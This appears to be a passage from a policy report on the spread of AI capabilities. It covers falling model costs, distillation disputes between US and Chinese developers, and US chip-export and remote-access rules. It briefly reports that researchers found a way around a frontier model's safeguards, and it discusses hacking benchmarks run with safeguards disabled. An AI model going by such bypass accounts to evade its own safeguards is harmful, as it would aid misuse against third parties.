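Licences like those in Beijing's draft apply to particular models, but abilities also spread because building and running a model of a given standard costs less each year. Abilities that only the richest laboratories can afford now will later be affordable for a mid-sized company and then for a small group, even if no one decides to share anything.

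### Two effects of efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of training to better hardware and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms reach the same result in fewer operations. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. Training a model to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

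Their formula is p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and the algorithm f_a turns those operations into performance p. As both functions improve over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). A given budget also buys more performance, so those who already spend the most get further ahead (the *performance effect*).

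Pilz and his co-authors illustrate this with a large AI developer, a medium-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer gains the capability first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then, the large developer has abilities that the other two cannot afford. An ability can therefore spread widely while the leading developers stay ahead.

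The simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of each improvement, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, and frontier companies have stopped explaining their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Both changes widen the leaders' advantage. Open-weight models narrow it, because anyone who downloads one avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it. The running cost is therefore what matters to most third parties, while the training cost determines how many developers, in France or the Gulf as well as in China, can make a model worth publishing.

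The two effects give defenders some hope. If the biggest spenders usually discover a dangerous ability first, they have time before others get it to warn governments and to use their stronger model to find software flaws and get them fixed. Even if models stop improving, the biggest spenders can run many more copies than an attacker can.

Pilz and colleagues see limits to how well a better model can protect against a weaker one. Some fields may favour the attacker whoever has the better model. For example, a very good protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. The biggest spenders also don't always develop a capability first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so a dangerous biological tool could come from a modest laboratory. Finally, a handful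 of companies have the best models, while the likely targets include hospitals, water utilities and small banks, which benefit only if someone gives them the tools and they install the fixes. This takes time, and competition can shorten the time before attackers get similar models.

### How fast running costs fall

Estimates of the speed differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

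*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that gave the best value at each date, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. The fall was similar for software engineering, but that estimate is based on only 21 data points. Across all models, costs fell almost half as fast.

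Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had earlier found a faster fall when it measured the price per token. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price per token can fall much faster than the cost of a finished task because newer models often use more tokens per question, especially "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer.

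In Epoch's later study, *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) deal with that problem by measuring the cost of answers. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for $0.0004 a question, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

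The main reason for caution is that these are test scores, and developers tune models for well-known tests. A cheap model that matches o3 on multiple-choice science questions may not match it on other tasks. The fall in cost also slows over time. Hindustan Times's *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch's finding that the cost of matching a new best score drops by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. At those rates, the cost falls by a factor of about 75 a year at first and less than 5 a year later.

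The slowest estimate comes from a price index by the economist Zhu (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* matches 21,024 list prices to a scale of model ability. At constant quality, the average price of the models on sale fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error (10 to 59 per cent). Zhu estimates no fall in the first seven months of 2026. Even for the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, which a buyer with little money would choose, the price per token fell by only 37 per cent a year at a middling level and 57 per cent at a higher one.

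Zhu's figures conflict less with Epoch's than they seem to. In both, as in the data from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall quickly for abilities near the frontier and slowly for those that are already cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A dangerous ability would start near the frontier, so the faster rates are probably the better guide to how quickly its price would fall in the first year or two.

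Zhu's August version also included a result for the price of a completed task. He withdrew it in November because the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. His source had counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and he had applied those counts to every earlier month. His per-task series also cannot be used to test Epoch's figure, because it covers few of the models that Epoch found cheapest.

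### From a rate to a date

Suppose a task costs C dollars today, an actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the task costs C divided by r to the power t. Setting that equal to B gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

For a task that costs $10,000 and an actor with $100, C/B is 100. The wait depends heavily on which study is right.

| Yearly fall (r) | Where the rate comes from | Years from $10,000 to $100 |
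|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | List prices per token at constant quality (Zhu) | 9.0 |
| 5 times | Cost of a fixed test score, low end (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.9 |
| 10 times | The same, high end | 2.0 |
| 13 times | Cheapest route to a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | 1.8 |
| 50 times | A rate within Epoch AI's range for token prices | 1.2 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in wealth produce fairly short delays. If prices fall tenfold each year, an actor with a tenth of another's budget waits one year longer. For a capability that costs $10,000 today, a government agency with that budget can buy it now, a gang with $1,000 can buy it next year, and someone with $100 can buy it the year after.

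By the same formula, if rivalry raised the yearly fall in price from 5-fold to 10-fold, the person with $100 would get the ability about ten months sooner. If it raised the fall only from 5-fold to 6-fold, they would get it three and a half months sooner. None of these studies estimates how much of the fall in price comes from rivalry between the two countries, so the size of this effect is an open question.

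A constant r is a simplification. If the quarterly price decline slows steadily from Epoch's 66 per cent to its 32 per cent over two years and then stays there, the $10,000 task reaches $100 in about 1.4 years but takes almost three more years to reach $1. Organised groups would be able to afford the task fairly soon, while people who want to run it thousands of times on almost no money would have to wait longer.

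The starting cost, C, has also been rising for the hardest work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. According to a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the cost per task has risen because models now finish longer tasks, but it is still roughly 3 per cent of what a person would charge. If that ratio holds for harmful tasks, an actor who could already hire a specialist can afford the model as soon as it is released, and falling prices would matter most to people who could never have paid for one.

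The formula also leaves out access. A cheap closed model still has its developer's safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the example of a 725-fold fall, is closed. Tabarrok argues from such cases that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, since the leading companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. That argument is about commercial competition and does little to ease concerns about misuse. Open-weight models have no enforceable safeguards, and Gundlach and colleagues found that as of November 2025 they gave the best value over the low and middle range of costs, with closed models ahead mainly where scores were highest.

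### Which competition lowers the price

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better technology on prices from the effect of competition. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of the chips, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. Closed models got cheaper faster, and the researchers took the difference as a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. This effect was a good deal smaller than that of algorithms. But competition also drives spending on the research that improves algorithms, so this method understates competition's total effect.

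Much of the competition is among American companies. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Chinese companies add to the pressure on prices, since many of the best open models are Chinese. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and found open models 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence.

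Zhu's index fell in steps as new models went on sale, with about 63 per cent of the fall coming in three months of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 contributed most to the February step, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 models account for nearly all of the May step, and its small GPT-5 models for most of the September one. OpenAI may have priced those models low because of DeepSeek or Google, but price data cannot show which. They do show that cheap, capable models came from both the United States and China, so a halt in one country would have left the other's models on sale.

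### Did chip controls make Chinese firms efficient?

In October 2022, the United States introduced export controls meant to slow Chinese developers by denying them the best chips. After DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to get more out of limited hardware. If so, the controls helped produce cheap, published models that third parties now use.

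The main evidence is DeepSeek's V3, a model released in December 2024. DeepSeek's engineers trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower links between chips to comply with the first US export controls. They rewrote low-level code to make better use of those links, which an American company with unrestricted chips had less reason to do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was.

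Much of V3's efficiency comes from a design called *mixture of experts*, which saves computation as follows:

1. An ordinary ("dense") language model uses nearly all its weights to process every token.
2. A mixture-of-experts model splits a large share of those weights into many separate blocks, the "experts".
3. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and picks a few.
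4. Only the chosen experts do any calculation, and the model adds up their results, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them, under 6 per cent, on any one token. This reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to keep the whole model loaded. This is why a model like Kimi K3 can be cheap per question at a hosting company and still be too large for a home computer. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value among open models at medium and high accuracy, while dense models were cheaper at low accuracy. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so other improvements may explain part of the gap.

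DeepSeek's technical report gives V3's training cost as $5.576 million. The company multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours it used, about 57 days on 2,048 chips, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. News coverage often compared it with American companies' total spending, which made the gap look far larger than it was.

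Good evidence suggests that most of the efficiency would have come without the controls. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Mistral released a strong open one in December 2023. The steep fall in the cost of image recognition that Pilz and colleagues describe had happened by 2022. Epoch lists the models that successively set the lowest price for each test milestone, and only two are Chinese, both from DeepSeek. The others are American or French, and their makers could buy any chip they liked. The lists probably understate China's part because they include none of Alibaba's Qwen models, but they show that companies can cut costs without a chip shortage.

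Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 cost roughly what the existing trend implied for a model of its quality at that date. He supports export controls and sells a competing product, so he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his argument fits Gundlach and colleagues' later estimate of steady algorithmic gains. It also fits the performance effect, because a company with 100,000 chips that doubles its efficiency can train a model as if it had 200,000. Even companies with plentiful chips therefore have an incentive to use them more efficiently.

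The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek found first, and may have brought some forward by months, but they cannot explain a trend that was under way before they existed. It may matter more to third parties that DeepSeek published its methods in detail while American companies were keeping theirs secret, because developers anywhere could then copy the savings.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is even weaker evidence for the backfire theory. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, Moonshot had found a way around the chip shortage.

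### Distillation

Developers can make capable models more cheaply through distillation as well as through efficiency gains. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to answer the same way. The developer does not get the stronger model's weights and still needs a decent model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of producing good training examples, which is an expensive part of making a capable model.

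Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legal. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1, to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and published all six. R1's licence lets others train models on its outputs too, but American companies' terms of service forbid customers to use a closed model's answers to build a competitor.

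Distillation can transfer an ability from a closed model to a published one, which third parties can use. In that case, secrecy at OpenAI or Anthropic would delay the spread of the ability only until another firm had collected enough of the closed model's answers and trained on them.

### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models in violation of its terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That summer, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of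 Anthropic's Fable.

The strongest claim comes from Congress. The November report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee claims that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting those models' answers. It also says that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. At least some of the transfer, then, is business that American companies chose to do.

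DeepSeek has denied the central charge, telling *Nature*'s peer reviewers in 2025, when they were assessing its R1 paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. That would explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which some users took as proof of copying.

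There is little independent evidence for the accusations. The strongest proof would be in the American companies' account records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and those companies compete with the firms they accuse. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the R1 paper, said he could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that its method was good enough to work without them.

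None of this rules out large-scale copying. Anthropic's count is specific, and 13 million exchanges are hard to explain as ordinary use. But the count doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its own small models, so on Anthropic's numbers the charge against the most famous Chinese developer is the weakest. The public evidence is mainly about the number of exchanges, and showing that Chinese progress mostly rests on copying would require evidence of how much they helped.

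### What distillation copies badly

A model trained on Claude's answers would learn from plenty of programming but little on attacking software, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help. The Decoder suggested that this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 averaged 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent. The British and American institutes that ran the test had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so those models showed skills that a paying customer would almost never see.

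If this explanation is right, the safeguards that stop a closed model from giving customers hacking help also keep that help out of the data a rival can collect. Safeguards on closed models would then slow proliferation through open models.

K3's results do not prove it, though, because a developer that concentrated on popular tests without any distillation would produce the same pattern of strong general scores and weak hacking. The Chinese models have also lagged in hacking since at least early 2025, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 on the same test.

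The protection may not last long either. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI (which the report calls Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report's foreword does not name the developer or the test, and one result on exploits does not measure every hacking skill. If the result holds, Z.AI either trained the skill itself or got it as a by-product of better general programming, and filters on hacking questions would not have prevented either.

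## Exports of chips, data centres and AI services

Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A third party can buy chips, rent time on someone else's, or pay a foreign company to run a model for it, and Washington and Beijing both promote these sales. Unlike someone who publishes a model, a seller knows its buyer and has a contract with it, and some contracts let the seller end the arrangement later. The danger therefore depends on whether the buyer ends up with the chips themselves or only with access to a service, as well as on how much it buys.

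### What a supplier can take back

The table runs from the export that a supplier can reverse most easily to the one that it cannot reverse at all.

| What the partner gets | Misuse it permits | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a closed model | Whatever gets past the refusals and filters | Requests, answers and the account behind them | All use, within hours |
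| A closed model on servers in the partner's country, which the supplier runs | The same, plus theft of the weights by someone with access to the building | The same, unless local law or the contract limits it | All use, as long as it controls the servers |
| Chips that the partner owns | Anything that a published or home-made model can do, and renting the chips to others | Who bought them, and whatever the contract lets it inspect | Later deliveries, repairs and software updates |
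| Weights that the partner holds | Anything the model can do once the user has removed its refusals | Nothing | Nothing |

When people use a model remotely, someone who wants help with a crime has to trick it or break the job into pieces that look innocent, and the supplier can still find those pieces in its logs. Governments that want their citizens' data to stay in the country may prefer to run the same model on local servers, but the supplier's control then depends on locks, encryption and the loyalty of the staff. A host government could seize the machines, and if it extracted the weights, it would have them permanently.

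Chips are general-purpose, so a health ministry that buys them to read medical scans can use them for anything else, and the seller cannot see what they are running. The seller can refuse to ship more chips or withhold repairs and updates, but the chips already delivered will keep running for years.

A buyer with both chips and published weights can run a model without depending on a supplier, and it needs few chips to do so. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so twenty can hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes and a few more can hold its working data. Export limits set in the thousands of chips therefore do little to stop a state agency or a rich gang from running K3 privately, but they do limit who can train a comparable model or serve one to millions of people.

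### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced the Framework for AI Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for its clients, the rule put countries into three groups:

- a US-led group with almost unlimited access to advanced American chips;
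- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, with no access;
- dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each with a national cap on the total computing power it could import.

A company from the middle group could get more than six times its country's cap if it passed a demanding security certification. The rule also restricted exports of model weights.

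This policy came closer than any other American policy on AI exports to treating third parties as a risk in themselves. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the government wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. The caps would have slowed a middle-group state that wanted to build very large data centres, but they would have done little to stop a small non-state group that needed twenty chips.

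The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration objected that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and harmed diplomatic relations. None of these objections was about misuse. The diplomatic objection relates to China because countries whose access the United States limits have a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. The text stayed on the books, unenforced, until the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this also removed the control on model weights.

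### Selling the American stack

In place of rationing, the Trump administration set out to sell. In the summer of 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14320, on promoting exports of the American AI stack, and Commerce built the American AI Exports Program to carry it out. Groups of companies ("consortia") apply with a package that covers AI hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, cybersecurity and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the help that a winning group may get:

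- lobbying of foreign governments by American officials;
- promotion at official events;
- priority when the government considers export controls on a particular deal;
- easier access to federal finance.

Chinese companies and technology may not take part, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

Applications to the American AI Exports Program closed on 30 June 2026, and the US Commerce Department received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it chose the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, some leading more than one. By then the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The chosen consortia get government support but no contract, according to Free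 Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

Much of what these groups sell is easy to take back. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package in which AI agents run on Salesforce's own cloud, on American infrastructure, so a foreign ministry that bought it would be renting a service. A second route, opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. That could include selling hardware alone, which is much harder to reverse.

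Officials rarely named China when they gave their reasons. Michael Kratsios of the White House spoke of "cementing America's position as the indispensable engine of secure, cutting-edge AI". William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for trade, mentioned American jobs and wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on American "technology, standards, and values". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes the aim more directly as getting foreign governments and businesses to choose American AI over Chinese AI. The exclusion of Chinese suppliers fits that account, but a government seeking only export revenue would also promote its own companies.

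It is also unclear how much the programme adds to exports. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If most of the 33 consortia sell what they would have sold without help, rivalry has mostly relabelled these exports rather than increased them.

US diplomacy on AI explicitly aims to beat China. Through Pax Silica, the State Department is building a bloc for AI and chip supply chains that relies less on Chinese technology. Soon after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the under secretary of state Jacob Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed its "Declaration on AI Opportunity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Helberg called the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". Several partners are signing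 despite disagreeing with him. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios during a visit for the Pax Silica event that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

### The Gulf deals

The largest officially recorded exports are chips for the Gulf. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allocates up to 100,000 to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Like other Gulf states in earlier deals, Qatar accepted rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security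 (BIS) will monitor compliance.

By a rough calculation, 100,000 chips would take about five weeks to complete 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in China's draft export controls, if they were only as fast as H100s and ran at a third of their rated speed. QAI would also need researchers, data and methods that it may not have, and it would have to divert the chips from serving customers. Still, Washington has agreed to sell a small state enough hardware for a training run larger than any ChinaTalk has estimated for a published Chinese model.

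The 300,000 chips should not all be counted as spread that the race caused. Qatar needs Washington's permission largely because American officials fear that advanced chips will reach China through third countries. Without the rivalry, Nvidia could probably sell to Qatar as it sells to any other rich customer, and QAI might have had its chips earlier. But the rivalry also gives officials a reason to permit sales to countries they want on their side. The first premise requires that the rivalry increase the spread of chips overall, which is doubtful, and the rivalry may even reduce that spread.

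### What China can export

China competes abroad on price. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official now at a commission that advises Congress on China, told a panel that China can supply models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at much lower cost. She called this "another example of the Huawei strategy", referring to the telecoms and chip company whose cheap networks spread through the developing world. She warned that poorer countries could come to depend on equipment that does not work with American systems. Huawei has also expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times report. Neither account gives figures for Huawei's AI chips or cloud services abroad.

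China's limited supply of chips suggests that there are few Huawei data centres abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) states that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. American firms design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. A Huawei data centre abroad therefore uses chips that Chinese developers want at home, which limits how many Beijing can support.

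American rules add to the shortage. In May 2025, on the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that using, buying or financing Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world probably breaks US export law. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that does business with American banks has to take that seriously. A year later BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips follows Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), so a Chinese cloud provider needs a licence to fill a data centre in Jakarta with Nvidia's best chips. But in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China itself.

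### Chinese models on American chips

Despite the shortage, Chinese models reach users all over the world, and Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick explain how:

1. American companies build data centres at home and abroad and fill them with American chips.
2. They rent some of the capacity to hosting companies, also called "inference providers".
3. The providers download open-weight Chinese models and offer them by the token.
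4. Users get a Chinese model without any Chinese hardware.

At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, and Nvidia publishes resources that help companies run Chinese models on its chips. The three researchers call this a contradiction in American policy, because chip sales help Chinese developers win the users that Washington wants for American models. These sales can also earn the developers money, for example through the deals that Moonshot requires from large hosts of K3.

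The finding is partly reassuring about the risk of misuse, because hosts such as Amazon can close accounts and answer to American authorities. But a user whom Amazon turns away can try at least 15 other hosts, so the protection depends on the least careful of them. If Washington cut off the chips that serve Chinese models, ordinary users would lose their easiest access, but a group with twenty chips of its own would be unaffected.

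Chinese firms supply the models and American firms supply the hardware, so the two countries' exports together give a country like Brazil more access to AI than either country could offer alone. Neither government planned this combination, and many American officials would like to undo it.

### The June 2026 order and the allies

The order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 tested how Washington would use its power to withdraw access to AI. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic complained that the letter gave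 no details of the security concern. The company later said that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a summary of its statement by MLex (2026).

The order is therefore weak evidence that rivalry with China leads Washington to withhold AI. Anthropic understood the danger to be misuse by anyone who learned the trick, and the order shut out everyone who was not American, including British engineers. Rivalry probably did give Washington the means to issue the order, because Washington built up its controls on AI exports mainly against China.

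*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption from the ban and was told there was "zero chance". Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen replied, in effect, that Europe lacks the large data centres and the electricity, and that Mistral has fallen far behind.

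Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not match models like Fable and should secure access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Such investment can give host countries leverage too. An American company that has spent billions on a data centre in Norway or Qatar could lose money if the host government turns hostile, and the host may be able to use that risk to keep its access.

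Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under Biden, expected the calls for sovereignty to lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". If he is right, the cut-off will have moved partners from AI that Washington can withdraw to AI that nobody can withdraw. This is still a forecast. Ministers and researchers have asked for independence, but asking is much easier than replacing a supplier.

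Under the settlement, Fable 5 came back gradually, but the government cleared Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only for organisations in the United States. Anthropic said it would work with the government to widen access for foreign partners. Until then, defenders in allied countries lack a tool that American defenders have.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

The evidence that rivalry leads Washington to withhold is much clearer for rented chips. For years, companies in China that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to an October 2023 rule that barred sales to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether renting counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*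 (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that a company selling computing as a service ships nothing to the user and so falls outside export law. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, bringing in far more than the size of their economies would suggest.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The US government also suspects it of diverting Nvidia chips into China, though this remains an allegation. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

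Days later, on 16 November, BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect on the 19th. Under its main test, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another country on an American list. The test can also apply to chips that arrived years ago, if the data centre changes how it uses them. Operators that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

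Twelve million units of computing power equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take 750 similar chips about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than four years, even at full rated speed. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model like V3 slowly, but not one close to the frontier.

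The rule targets Chinese developers, but it also affects third parties. The list covers 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, so companies there lose the same access to rented chips. Exporters also now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", with an exception for American companies that file reports. That exception encourages American ownership of chips in those countries, which makes it easier for Washington to cut off a user. The United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement too, except for transactions among buyers that Washington has already approved. In this case, rivalry with China reduced what dangerous states can get and shifted other countries towards access that a supplier can withdraw.

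Critics accused Lutnick of leaving loopholes open while the rule was delayed, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he did not want to anger Beijing during trade talks. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which will surprise data-centre owners who relied on its earlier advice. Congress had been considering a bill to give BIS the power to restrict such rentals, which may suggest that BIS lacked it. If a court sides with the owners, the rule may not survive in its present form.

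### Do exports give the supplier control?

Supporters of exports argue that a country set on having AI will get it from someone, and that the supplier should be American. An American contract can set security terms, officials can watch for breaches, and the threat of a cut-off gives the buyer a reason to comply. Sharaf made a similar argument to Axios, saying that having American technology deployed around the world matters for US security.

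The threat to cut off supply works only on a buyer that cannot easily replace the supplier. Nearly every chip buyer is in that position, because China has too few chips to sell and American guidance makes using Huawei's legally risky. Few buyers of models are, except for the most demanding work. Moonshot published K3 less than two months after the June order. Washington therefore applied its strongest form of pressure to models, for which partners had the best substitute, and each further use will give them another reason to switch. A threat to withhold chips would be harder to escape but slower to take effect, because buyers keep the chips they have.

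Oversight has a weaker record. Chinese companies rented American chips in Southeast Asia for about three years after the 2023 rule before Washington said explicitly that this needed a licence. The customer checks in the new rule also focus on ownership. An operator has to find out whether a customer has a Chinese or Russian parent company but has much less reason to ask what the customer is doing, so a ransomware gang that rents 30 chips through a shell company in Cyprus could pass. The checks that the Gulf deals require may go further, but Commerce has published few details.

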